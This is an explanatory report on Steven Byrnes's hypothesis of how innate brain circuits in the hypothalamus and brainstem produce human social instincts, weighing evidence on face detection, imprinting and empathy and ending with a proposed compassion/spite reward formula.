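# Human Social Instincts and the Innate Reward Signals Behind Them

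## Innate rewards, learned desires and how the brain connects them

Social instincts are the inborn tendencies that lead people to care about one another and what others think of them. Compassion, loneliness, pride and guilt all seem to draw on these instincts, though psychologists have never agreed on how much of each feeling is inborn and how much people learn from their culture. One recent attempt to explain these feelings starts from learning algorithms. Its proponents suppose that evolutionarily old parts of the brain compute certain signals, without which a learning creature would not care about others at all. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the idea furthest, in essays he began publishing in 2022.

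In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks you are stupid. The remark hurts, even though Rita hasn't touched you or taken anything from you, and perhaps nothing will ever come of it. What in a brain could make a remark about politics unpleasant?

### Rewards, drives and desires

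Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. The learner acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that actions that came before a high score become more likely and those that came before a low score become less likely. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero, which gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. All its strategy develops from that scoring rule. If the score were always zero, AlphaZero would have nothing to learn from and would keep moving at random.

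In this report, a reward signal is a positive or negative signal inside the brain that makes whatever preceded it more or less attractive. In everyday speech, the reward is the food or the money. An innate drive is a circuit, specified by the genes, that issues reward signals under certain conditions, such as eating when hungry. A desire is a learned concept that has come to seem good or bad because reward signals followed it. For example, a person can learn to want a particular bakery's lemon tart by eating one while hungry. The hunger drive issues a positive reward signal, which makes the thought of the tart attractive from then on.

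"Rita", "politics" and "stupid" are learned concepts, just like the tart. Byrnes thinks an innate drive explains the hurt better than learning alone does. Learning might explain it because people who think you stupid tend not to help you, so a lifetime of ordinary rewards and punishments could make their low opinion unpleasant. But small children crave admiration even when it brings them nothing visible. Adults differ a great deal in how much they crave it, and some psychopaths seem not to crave it at all. Sensitivity to pain and hunger also varies between people, whereas useful learned tricks don't vary like that (practically everyone works out that fingernails are good for scratching an itch). These are one observer's impressions, and none of them would settle the matter alone.

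Hunger shows what such a drive might look like as an actual piece of brain. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the base of the brain, contains a distinct population of neurons that, as Byrnes reads the evidence, carry out something like a short program. If the body is under-nourished, they do the following:

- produce the sensation of hunger;
- start rewarding the cortex for getting food;
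- reduce fertility and growth;
- reduce sensitivity to pain.

Only the second item is a reward signal. The others change the body or feelings directly and require no learning. Byrnes expects that a similar small circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem underlies the wish to be liked and admired. He finds this more plausible because researchers have already traced several social behaviors in rodents to groups of hypothalamic neurons. He does not claim to have identified the human circuit, which would be hard to find because the human hypothalamus is too small and deep for ordinary brain scanners to show well.

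### A part that learns and a part that steers

The hunger neurons belong to what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which work from birth. For instance, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. The rest of the brain is the Learning Subsystem, which consists of the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala, the cerebellum and a few other areas, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. According to Byrnes, these areas learn from scratch.

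Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026) defines a brain area as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights learns this way, and so does memory, which is very useful to an animal but only once it has something to recall.

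Byrnes's learning-from-scratch hypothesis does not imply that the cortex is a blank slate. Genes fix its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, and he would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms. The learning also does not always come from the outside world. A songbird's brainstem, for example, might be able to judge a good song but hold no recipe for singing one. The bird would then learn its song by trial and error, and most people would still rightly call the song innate. Steering circuits can also change with experience, but in a much narrower way than building up a model of the world. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because a circuit in its hypothalamus works roughly like a counter of victories.

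Recent atlases of the mouse brain give some support to the division between learning and steering areas. The greatest variety of neuron types is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighboring deep structures. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but largely repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko infer that the learning areas grew by copying a standard module, and the steering areas by adding one specialized circuit after another. They also write that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering areas can cause thirst, itch, nausea and even the experience of social isolation.

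This fits Byrnes's account well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and Macosko's preprint has not been peer reviewed. They also use the same names for the two parts as Byrnes does, so their work can't simply count as an independent discovery of the split. And any innate knowledge in the cortex might lie in how its cells connect, which a count of cell types would miss. Byrnes's account does have other supporters. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a writer who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls the account a remarkable synthesis.

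### The symbol grounding problem

Your understanding of Rita's remark is a particular pattern of firing in your cortex. If Byrnes is right, the drive that makes the remark hurt is in the hypothalamus or brainstem, so something has to connect the two.

Genes can't wire those cortical neurons to the drive, because they can't specify in advance which neurons those will be. Your genome was complete before you met Rita, heard of politics or learned how people insult one another indirectly. Your experiences determined which cells now represent "she thinks I'm stupid", and nothing marks them as the cells for that thought. In another person's brain, different cells represent it.

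A learning algorithm might find the connection, but it would need a ground-truth signal to correct it, meaning a signal that is not itself learned and that supplies the right answer after the event. This is fairly easy for food, because taste reaches the brainstem by a fixed route and a circuit there can register sugar without any concept of a lemon tart. It is harder for contempt, which no sense organ detects.

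Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem because innate circuits have to respond to learned concepts, which carry no labels. He admits that a reader could take the problem as a refutation of the whole framework, since if there is no way to ground the symbols, the brain cannot learn its concepts from scratch. He thinks evolution probably found ways around the problem.

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend), took the puzzle further in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), which compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but beforehand the engineer can't say where in the network the concept will sit or how the network will encode it, and so can't write code that looks it up. Turner argues that the genome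 is in the same position with the concept of death, so it can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. A hardwired detector for cute faces would be quite feasible, however, because it could use raw sensory signals, and the nerve cells that carry those signals out of the eye sit in predictable places.

His list of things that no hardwired circuit can detect directly includes thinking about your family, thinking about cheating on your partner, and thinking that someone has higher status than you. The last is close to Rita's case.

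Turner doubts that the genome can rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in every brain, because people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. If a circuit detected the concept of a person only in its usual location, it would miss the concept in these people, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. They do care about other people, so either no such circuit exists or it doesn't matter much. Turner put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

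A commenter objected that the cortex learns in large part to predict signals from inside the body, so merely thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old fear circuitry. The genome could then influence the response to that thought through bodily signals, without specifying where the brain represents it. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but asked what evidence showed that it extended to abstract concepts. His argument counts against a circuit that looks up a concept, but much less against one that trains a learner to find the concept, provided that a ground-truth signal is available.

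Turner concludes that whatever the genome hardcodes must be fairly simple, and he leaves open how people come to care about each other. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022) guessed that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode to write down, and everything an adult likes or desires might take millions or billions. The commenter based this on the gap between some 25,000 genes and some 100 trillion connections between neurons. Thousands of lines could specify quite a few social drives, if each can be linked to the concepts it needs.

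### How a gosling finds its mother

Filial imprinting is the simplest case in which a drive might become connected to a concept. A gosling fixes on a conspicuous object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it. Normally the object is its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers will follow other animals, or even boots and boxes.

Byrnes sketches a circuit that would do this. Its central part is a short-term predictor, which learns to map what the bird is currently perceiving or thinking to an innate reaction. Here the output is a score for "mother".

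1. At hatching, the predictor takes its inputs from the gosling's visual areas and sends its output down a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem. The score means nothing yet.
2. During the critical period, a simple image processor in the brainstem (the optic tectum) scans the scene for anything roughly mother-like. Its standards are low, as the boots and boxes show.
3. When the processor finds something, it sends a ground-truth signal to the predictor. The predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment produces a high score.
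4. When the critical period ends, the corrections stop for good. The predictor stays as it is.
5. From then on, the Steering Subsystem uses the score to compute reward. The gosling gets reward for being near the object and looking at it, and also for planning to get near it.

In this scheme, the genes specify only a crude detector, a timetable and an output line, and the gosling learns to recognize its own mother from experience. The steering circuits can respond to "mother" without a label because the signal always arrives on the same line. The predictor also becomes more selective than the detector that trained it. A boot can trigger the detector, but a gosling that has imprinted on a particular goose follows that goose.

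Byrnes says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply and offers the circuit as practice in thinking about such algorithms. So the sketch is best taken as showing that the problem can be solved, and researchers would still need to check how real geese do it.

A reader of the essay found a weakness in the fourth step. A predictor that freezes after only three hours can never learn the mother's voice or smell. Worse, it will slowly lose track of her if the patterns that represent her drift as the bird's visual areas go on learning. Byrnes answered that drift may be less of a problem in brains than in artificial networks. He said the obvious fix, having the predictor train itself towards full certainty whenever it is more than 95 percent sure that it has found the mother, might keep it on target. But with no independent ground truth, the predictor might also change until it responded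 to patterns in noise. He suggested that the mechanism could instead shut down as the goose grows up and be replaced by an attachment to familiar geese in general.

In Byrnes's sketch of a small child's fear of strangers, experience can correct the predictors. Innate heuristics in the brainstem detect a nearby adult and trigger fear by default. This fear serves as a ground-truth signal, so the child's predictors learn to predict fear around this person. If the stranger then stays, plays and does no harm, other circuits relax the child, and the predictors learn to predict calm instead. At the next visit, the steering circuits follow that prediction. Byrnes doesn't insist that children work this way either.

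In both sketches, a crude detector can pick up what matters by its look, sound or smell, but Rita's opinion of you has none of these. A brainstem detector may get something from her face and voice, but not that she meant you when she talked about voters who can't read a budget. Some innate understanding of other minds would make the problem easier, and many scientists think the brain has it.

### Does the cortex start with knowledge of its own?

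Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that infants begin life with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and number, among other things. The philosopher Carruthers argues for a related view in *Innateness in Mind*, using "innate" to mean "unlearned". Everyone agrees that some learning machinery is innate, because learning requires a mechanism that already exists. The dispute is over whether humans have a few general learning mechanisms or many specialized ones, each with built-in information about its own subject. One possible specialized mechanism he considers is a faculty for representing other people's mental states. If this faculty were already present in a predictable place in the cortex, the genome could specify how to connect a drive to it.

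Carruthers uses the Saharan desert ant to show that even a simple animal can have a learning system specialized for one job. The ant wanders until it finds food and then walks straight home, because it has tracked its direction from the sun and its distance from its steps. Byrnes can accept much of this, because a bias about how to learn is compatible with learning from scratch. Programmers give many image-recognition networks a built-in bias towards small local patterns that may appear anywhere in a picture, for example, and those networks still start from random weights. Byrnes's view does rule out usable concepts that exist in the cortex before any learning.

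The two views disagree most directly about the evidence from infants. Carruthers infers that a capacity is innate when natural selection would have favored it, it emerges reliably under very different conditions, and it appears early in infancy with little opportunity to learn. Byrnes questions how much early appearance can show. A three-month-old has already had some four million waking seconds in which to learn, and learning may begin in the womb. Even an unlearned ability may belong to the brainstem, where his hypothesis allows it. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over only slowly, during the first year and beyond. Some famous findings may also be mistaken. Newborns stick out their tongues at adults who do the same, but this may not be imitation, because flashing lights and bursts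 of music produce the same response.

Byrnes's positive arguments come from the structure of brain tissue. He thinks that every part of the cortex runs a broadly similar algorithm, although some parts handle vision and others language or planning. That would be hard to explain unless the same kind of learner received different inputs in different places. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each of those connections, and any neurons that receive the randomly mixed signals have to learn how to use them.

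The evidence from vision is the hardest for Byrnes to explain. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that animals with no visual experience, because their eyelids were sewn shut, already have cortical neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, and that connections between layers of the cortex are more specific than random mixing would suggest. Byrnes can reply that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth might serve as practice data for the cortex. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on newborns, because almost any ability they show could have been learned in the womb. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it led to good explanations, so someone who doesn't already find those explanations good has less reason to accept it.

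How much the theory would lose if the nativists were right depends on how much is inborn. If the cortex had an inborn concept of contempt at a fixed location, the genome could wire the drive directly to it, and Byrnes's indirect routes would be unnecessary. Inborn cells that respond to edges would make no difference. An inborn concept of an agent, of the kind Spelke proposes, is an intermediate case. It could signal to a drive that Rita has a mind, but the drive would still need a signal of what Rita feels and whether she feels it about you. Turner notes that his own argument does not strictly require learning from scratch, because concepts could be inaccessible to the genome even in a cortex that starts with some structure.

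## How the brain might register what another person feels

Suppose you are hurt and scared, and Bob laughs at you. In *“Little glimpses of empathy” as the foundation for social emotions*, Byrnes observes that you feel most crushed when you think of Bob's amusement, and that your reaction grows as his amusement becomes more vivid to you. He calls this kind of glimpse a transient empathetic simulation, meaning a brief, involuntary readout of what another person seems to feel, and he suspects that such glimpses are the key ingredient of social instincts.

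A drive that received these readouts would have much of the information needed to respond to Rita. But the glimpse of Bob's amusement is itself an unlabeled, learned pattern in your cortex. Even if a circuit in the hypothalamus could recognize the pattern as amusement, it would still have to distinguish Bob's amusement from yours.

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a way to do both. Its four ingredients are innate detectors, predictors that extend the detectors' reach, some control over attention and learning, and a readout that combines all of these. He considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about attention control and the readout, which he had been exploring for a year or two. He describes the particular social drives he builds from these ingredients as speculative and oversimplified at best. He also says that an earlier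 essay of his, which asked whether spatial attention might reveal an empathetic simulation, was simply wrong. The May 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* draws on the same kinds of mechanism and still has the subtitle "a sketch".

### Innate detectors

The first ingredient is a detector that performs a fixed calculation on sensory data and triggers an innate reaction, as when a mouse runs from a bird. Byrnes's examples of triggers include the sight of a slithering snake, the taste of rotten food and, for a male dog, the smell of a female in heat. The visual detectors respond to fairly simple blobs and patterns of motion, so they make mistakes that a person looking carefully would not. A spider detector will respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that sits still. It can still be useful because it works before the animal has learned anything about spiders.

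Byrnes places most of the visual detectors in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The inferior colliculus would do the same job for sounds, and a nucleus in the medulla for tastes. He isn't certain that the visual calculations happen in the superior colliculus rather than a neighboring nucleus, and he warns that one can't always take the papers on this subject at face value.

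Byrnes thinks that practically every animal also has detectors for conspecifics, or members of its own species. Animals mate with, fight, nurse and huddle with their own kind, and they do some of this without having to learn it, so some innate circuit must detect conspecifics. In humans, the detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Byrnes proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the conspecific flag. He has no particular evidence about where it is, but he would guess that it is among the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus, since those are often involved in social behavior. An experimenter could search for it by first finding the face detector, then tracing its outputs and studying each target in turn.

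### Are faces special from birth?

Researchers have studied the face detector more directly than any other part of this scheme. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved patterns in front of forty newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a proper face pattern than a blank or either of two scrambled faces, and none of them had seen a real face before. Other psychologists doubted the result or ignored it. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* later reported that the result held up in new experiments, and that both the features and their arrangement seem to matter in the first hour of life. The preference weakens during the second month.

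One objection is that the babies might already have learned about faces. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* that most newborns in these studies have had several hours of visual experience when the test begins. Babies might also learn about faces in the womb. In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025) found that electrical responses to faces and to a chessboard differed in babies about five hours old, and they suggest that a fetus may learn what a face is like by touching its own. But their final sample was only eleven babies, and a chessboard differs from a face in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about faces in particular.

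Researchers can more easily control what chicks experience. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, review experiments in which newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face preferred face-like patterns. Kobylkov, Vallortigara and their colleagues also recorded from neurons in the forebrain of chicks that had never seen a face. Some of these neurons responded strongly to three dark features arranged like a face, and much less when the pattern was upside down or asymmetric. The chicks seem unlikely to have learned this arrangement by touching their own heads.

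Another objection is that newborns may simply prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, or with coarse detail, and faces have both. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that neither property alone explains the results. Babies and chicks prefer an upright face pattern to the same pattern inverted, which has the same coarse detail, and neither shows a general preference for top-heavy patterns. A purely sensory explanation would need several filters working together. Byrnes's account is probably compatible with either answer, because a few crude filters that together pick out faces in a baby's normal surroundings would do everything he needs a detector to do, whether or not they count as one.

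Monkeys raised without seeing faces are harder for him to explain. They fail to develop "face patches", the areas of the temporal cortex that respond selectively to faces, which fits a cortex that learns from scratch. But they also show no interest in faces, and an animal with an innate face detector ought to show some. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that normally raised monkeys in the same study were drawn to faces before their face patches appeared, so the attraction didn't depend on the patches. They think long deprivation may have disrupted the other monkeys' development more generally. That is plausible, but the deprived monkeys were already juveniles when they were scanned, so the study can't show whether they were ever drawn to faces.

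It is also unclear how long the newborn's detector lasts. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe a theory in which an innate mechanism called CONSPEC first directs the baby towards faces, and a separate mechanism that learns from experience then replaces it. Adults may see faces in clouds because the innate detector is still active, but there is no direct evidence for this. If the detector stops working in infancy, an adult's conspecific flag would have to rely on other cues, such as voices, or on what the predictors learned while the detector was active.

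### Face signals in the midbrain

None of these experiments shows where the detector is. In 2014, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues reported in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* that three dark blobs on a bright oval produced faster responses in the superior colliculus than any other picture they showed to monkeys. Kobylkov and Vallortigara were cautious about such findings because neurons in this region had responded equally to upright and inverted face patterns, so the neurons may not be responding to the patterns as faces.

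Yu, Katz and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Short-latency preference for faces in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* (2024). Their preprint, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023), gives the details. They recorded from 222 neurons in two adult macaques that looked at the center of a screen while pictures appeared off to one side. The pictures showed faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and human-made objects, with 30 of each. They matched the five groups for contrast, size and fineness of detail so that a neuron couldn't seem to prefer faces just because the face pictures were bolder.

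The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared. By 60 milliseconds, roughly half of them responded differently to different kinds of object, and nearly all of those responded most strongly to faces. A computer could then use the neurons' firing to tell a face from something else with 80 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Object-selective areas of the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond, so the midbrain signal can't simply be a copy of theirs. The signal is coarse, however, and in the early part of the response the computer could tell upright faces from inverted ones only 59 percent of the time.

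The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* reports that Yu and colleagues had expected the face signal to reach the superior colliculus straight from the eye. To check, they injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The monkeys went nearly blind in one patch of their visual field, where they failed to look at 90 percent of targets, up from 13 percent. The neurons in the superior colliculus that covered the same patch almost stopped responding to any pictures. No known connection runs directly from the relay to the colliculus in primates, so the team concluded that the face signal most likely passes through the primary visual cortex.

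This is awkward for Byrnes's account, because a supposedly innate detector would get its data from an area that he says learns from scratch. The problem may be small, though, because the midbrain might need only edges from the cortex and no concept of a face. Yu and colleagues built a simple computer model of the primary visual cortex, with filters for edges of various sizes and angles, and found that a weighted sum of the filters' outputs could pick out faces about 80 percent of the time. Monkeys are also born with a map of the retina in their visual cortex, which would let the genome specify roughly where to connect. It is unknown whether the genome also sets the weights. In adult animals that have spent years looking at faces, the weights could equally well be learned.

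The published reply *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input from the primary visual cortex?* disputes this route. It cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex still respond to things they say they can't see. Research on these people suggests that structures below the cortex can help detect faces without the primary visual cortex. The reply also offers another explanation for why the neurons' visual responses fell. After damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the other side can suppress the superior colliculus on the damaged side, so the drug might have caused suppression as well as a loss of input. Yu and colleagues had found that the affected neurons kept up their normal activity when no picture was showing, which argues against a general shutdown but perhaps not against suppression of visual responses alone. The superior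 colliculus does receive direct input from the eye, an estimated 10 percent of the retina's projections, according to Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*.

Recordings from newborn monkeys would help most. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who took no part in the study, told The Transmitter that they would settle the debate about development. There is good evidence that some animals start life with a bias towards faces and that the midbrain of adult monkeys carries a fast face signal, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. A single flag that combines faces, voices and touch is still a hypothesis.

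### From seeing a person to thinking of one

A face detector cannot respond to a person who is absent. Yet people can feel warmly about a friend who lives abroad, just as they get nervous when told that a spider is behind them. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, the same kind of learner that let the gosling recognize its mother.

In the spider case, the ground-truth signal is the physiological arousal (a faster pulse, for instance) that the brainstem detector triggers at the sight of a real spider. The predictor gradually links arousal to the look of spiders, the word "spider" and perhaps a certain corner of the basement. Its output can then trigger the arousal without the detector. Another predictor would do the same for the conspecific flag, so that just thinking of your friend switches the flag on.

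The animal benefits because its crude inborn reactions come to draw on everything it has learned. Byrnes thinks most of these predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala and two nearby areas, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens. Certain cells in the cortex may do the same job. He suspects that the correcting signal reaches the predictors as dopamine, through a relay at the edge of the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain, but says he has not worked out the details.

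### Controlling what the predictor learns

A predictor links the reaction to whatever is in the cortex at the time, which may have nothing to do with what caused the reaction. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the edge of their view. If the predictor simply learned from that moment, it would link the fright to Taylor Swift.

He thinks the orienting reflex prevents this. The reflex turns your eyes and head towards the spider and forces your attention there. While you daydream, the higher visual areas of your cortex are largely cut off from your eyes, which is how you can picture a singer's new dress while looking at a swamp. Involuntary attention reconnects them. They then have to represent something consistent with what your eyes are receiving, so you stop picturing the dress and see the spider.

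The brainstem could also control when learning happens. In Byrnes's example, the predictor learns only while you are paying attention to what is in front of you. When you imagine or remember a spider, the predictor still produces its output, but its connections don't change. So it trains only on situations where the reaction is likely to be related to what you see. Byrnes thinks the chemical messenger acetylcholine probably helps with attention and possibly with the learning rate, but he lists several ways the learning rate might work and says he doesn't know which is right.

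Much of this has to happen within a fraction of a second. Byrnes argues that people greatly overestimate how continuous their awareness is, which would explain why they seem never to lose sight of the room when they daydream. For example, people miss large changes in a picture they are looking at. The cortex can also retrieve what it was representing half a second ago, which makes gaps hard to notice even in hindsight. He is probably right that introspection is a poor guide here, but that also means nobody can use it to confirm the brief shifts of attention that the rest of his account depends on.

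### A stressful boss

Byrnes illustrates the final ingredient with Zoe, a tyrannical boss who enjoys using her power over you. When she appears, your brain has to register both how the meeting is likely to feel to you and how Zoe feels. Byrnes suggests that two separate predictors do this. Both learn to predict your own physiological arousal, but from different information.

The first predictor uses what you see, and learns only while you are attending to it. Conversations with Zoe are often stressful, so it learns to produce a high output whenever she seems to be heading for your desk. Her own mood doesn't affect what it learns, so the output can be high even when she is happy.

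The second predictor uses your cortex's model of how a body feels from the inside. Sensing your own bodily state is called interoception, and Byrnes includes pain, temperature and gentle touch in it. This predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body. It learns that when you feel aroused, you are aroused, which seems almost too trivial to need learning. The predictor is useful because its output, like the gosling's score for "mother", reaches the innate circuits in a form they can use.

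When Zoe walks in, the two work together like this:

1. Her face or voice switches on the conspecific flag, and the orienting reflex makes your cortex represent Zoe.
2. The flag causes your attention to your own body to lapse for a fraction of a second.
3. The part of your cortex that models bodily feelings is now free of your own body, and settles on whatever best fits the rest of what you are thinking. Since you are thinking about Zoe, it settles on how she seems to feel.
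4. The second predictor responds as it would if the feeling were yours.
5. The Steering Subsystem receives the predictor's output while the flag is on, and treats it as information about somebody else.

If Zoe is cheerful, the first predictor signals arousal and the second does not. If she is stressed, the second predictor's output rises too, because of her stress and not because she frightens you. If a gentle colleague panicked, the first predictor would respond very little and the second would respond strongly.

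Attention to your own body has to drop out because otherwise your body would supply the answer. If you are calm when a stressed friend arrives, signals from your heart and stomach would hold your cortex's model of bodily feeling at "calm", and there would be no room in it for your friend's stress. Learning has to pause too. If it continued, the second predictor would find that your friend's stress often comes without any arousal of your own, and would learn to stop responding to it. (Some researchers think empathy would survive without such special arrangements.)

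The lapse also has to be fairly complete, because in Byrnes's scheme any signal of feeling that arrives while the flag is on counts as the other person's. If your own toothache got through, it would register as your friend's pain. Byrnes doesn't say how often the system makes this mistake. He also isn't sure what produces the lapse. It could be the same chemical system that directs attention, running in reverse, or a separate one that perhaps uses serotonin. He guesses that the predictor that learns from sight is in the amygdala and the one that learns from bodily feeling is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

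Byrnes admits that "empathetic simulation" is a rather grand name for this. Your concept of Zoe, as she looks now, only has to bring up your concept of stress. You don't need to take her perspective or share her stress for any length of time.

The brain may register some feelings more directly. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, found that the expression on a face changed the responses of 10 to 15 percent of neurons in the macaque superior colliculus after about 50 milliseconds. Most of these neurons responded most strongly to threatening or fearful faces. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, their preprint from that September, describes two largely separate groups, a fast one for threat and a slower one for fear. A detector for frightened faces could train a predictor of other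 people's fear, just as the gosling's crude detector trains its predictor of "mother", without requiring any lapse in your attention to your own body. Byrnes's readout would still have an advantage for feelings that don't show on the face and for expressions that have no detector.

### How a thought can be rewarding

An hour after a confusing conversation, you may realize that someone important was paying you a compliment, and feel pleased as soon as you do. A hurtful remark can work the same way if you only understand it on the drive home. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) treats such moments as cases where thinking alone produces a reward signal, which is not how most artificial reinforcement learning works.

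He explains the mechanism by comparing a spider you can see with one you only know is nearby. Both are dangerous, but the genome can build a detector only for the first. Any learning system generalizes to some extent, so after a few frights you will also dislike the thought of a spider behind the sofa. The question is whether this generalization happens before or after the reward signal.

Suppose you are punished only while your brain's spider detector is responding. When you see a spider, you receive a negative reward and learn to avoid similar situations. If you then close your eyes, the detector stops responding and the punishment stops. You may still dislike knowing that the spider is there for a while, but without further punishment, the learning algorithm gradually corrects the dislike as a mistake. You eventually learn to deal with spiders by closing your eyes.

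If a predictor also generalizes before the reward signal, the thought "there is a spider near me" still activates it when your eyes are shut. The predictor then triggers the innate reaction, and the Steering Subsystem issues a real negative reward. Closing your eyes no longer prevents that reward, so you keep treating a hidden spider as bad.

In the example of the spider and the daydream, the predictor does not unlearn its response even though no spider is visible, because it learns only while you are attending to what you see. Its output can also produce the reaction it predicts, which then seems to confirm the prediction. If you search the room and find nothing, you are attending again, and the predictor can resume correcting its response.

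The same mechanism lets a friend's misery trouble you when she is hundreds of miles away, because thinking of her can activate the conspecific flag and evoke an accompanying feeling. It works just as well when your belief is false. If you wrongly think Rita meant her remark to be hurtful, it hurts until you learn that she didn't.

### Feelings, but not thoughts

Byrnes's readout works only for feelings. You can also imagine what Zoe sees, for instance to work out whether the moon is visible to her. But if you imagine her looking at a saxophone, your hypothalamus can't use that information, because it has no circuit for saxophones. It does have circuits for arousal, body temperature, goosebumps and so on, so a predictor can send it signals about these in a form it can use. (Byrnes warns that everyday words for emotions never match such signals exactly.) His theory therefore implies that innate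 social circuits can react to what another person seems to feel, but never directly to what that person sees or thinks.

He finds that this fits everyday experience. Even when Rita's opinion is what hurts, on his account it would reach the innate circuit only as a feeling. You picture her thinking about you, and the picture includes a brief feeling of displeasure. The negative reward that follows becomes associated with the thought you were having, "she thinks I'm stupid", and after enough such episodes the thought is unpleasant in its own right. Byrnes relies on moments such as eye contact to explain how the circuit could tell that the displeasure concerns you.

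If he is right, imagining that someone has a low opinion of you, with no feeling attached to it, should hurt only because you have already learned to dislike low opinions. This prediction is hard to test on adults, who have had years to learn that dislike.

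## Compassion and spite

Suppose your neighbor has slipped on the ice and is clutching her wrist. If Byrnes's readout works, your Steering Subsystem receives a signal that someone else feels bad. That alone won't make you want to help, because a torturer also needs to know when his victim is in pain. Another circuit has to turn this information into a reward signal and treat friends and enemies differently. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a single "compassion/spite circuit" for both cases.

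### From another person's feeling to your reward

The circuit would work in four steps:

1. The sight, sound or thought of a person switches on the conspecific flag.
2. The readout signals whether that person seems to feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. The friend–enemy parameter decides what that feeling means for you. If the parameter is positive, the other person's pleasure gives you positive reward and their displeasure gives you negative reward. If it is negative, the signs swap.
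4. Your own physiological arousal makes the reward larger or smaller.

The friend–enemy parameter is a hypothesized innate variable in the Steering Subsystem. When it is mildly negative, you hate the person but probably leave them alone, and when it is extremely negative, you attack. Byrnes expects that one group of neurons represents "friend", another represents "enemy", and each suppresses the other, but he doesn't know where they are. He attributes the parameter's value mostly to other instincts. One contribution might be a drift towards "friend" when good things happen around someone. A person who feeds you when you are hungry would become a friend this way, without needing a prior social instinct.

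He added arousal because you may feel equally warm towards a neighbor and your boss, but more depends on your dealings with your boss, and you react more strongly to how your boss seems to feel. A brief jump in arousal as you recognize someone could signal how much depends on your dealings with them. The arousal has to be your own and not a simulation of theirs, so it would draw on the predictor that learns from what you see.

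Byrnes published the circuit as a diagram. A rough rendering of it as a formula is:

reward = C × A × F × P

C is 1 when the conspecific flag is on and 0 when it is off. A is your arousal, from 0 to 1. F is the friend–enemy parameter, from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. P is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. Byrnes's description of the circuit uses F only for its sign. Multiplying by its size is a guess, though it fits his later remark in *Social drives 1* that the circuit fires at full power when arousal and friendliness are both high. The numbers in these three cases are invented:

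| Who is suffering | C | A | F | P | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor you like | 1 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| A boss you like | 1 | 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| An enemy | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

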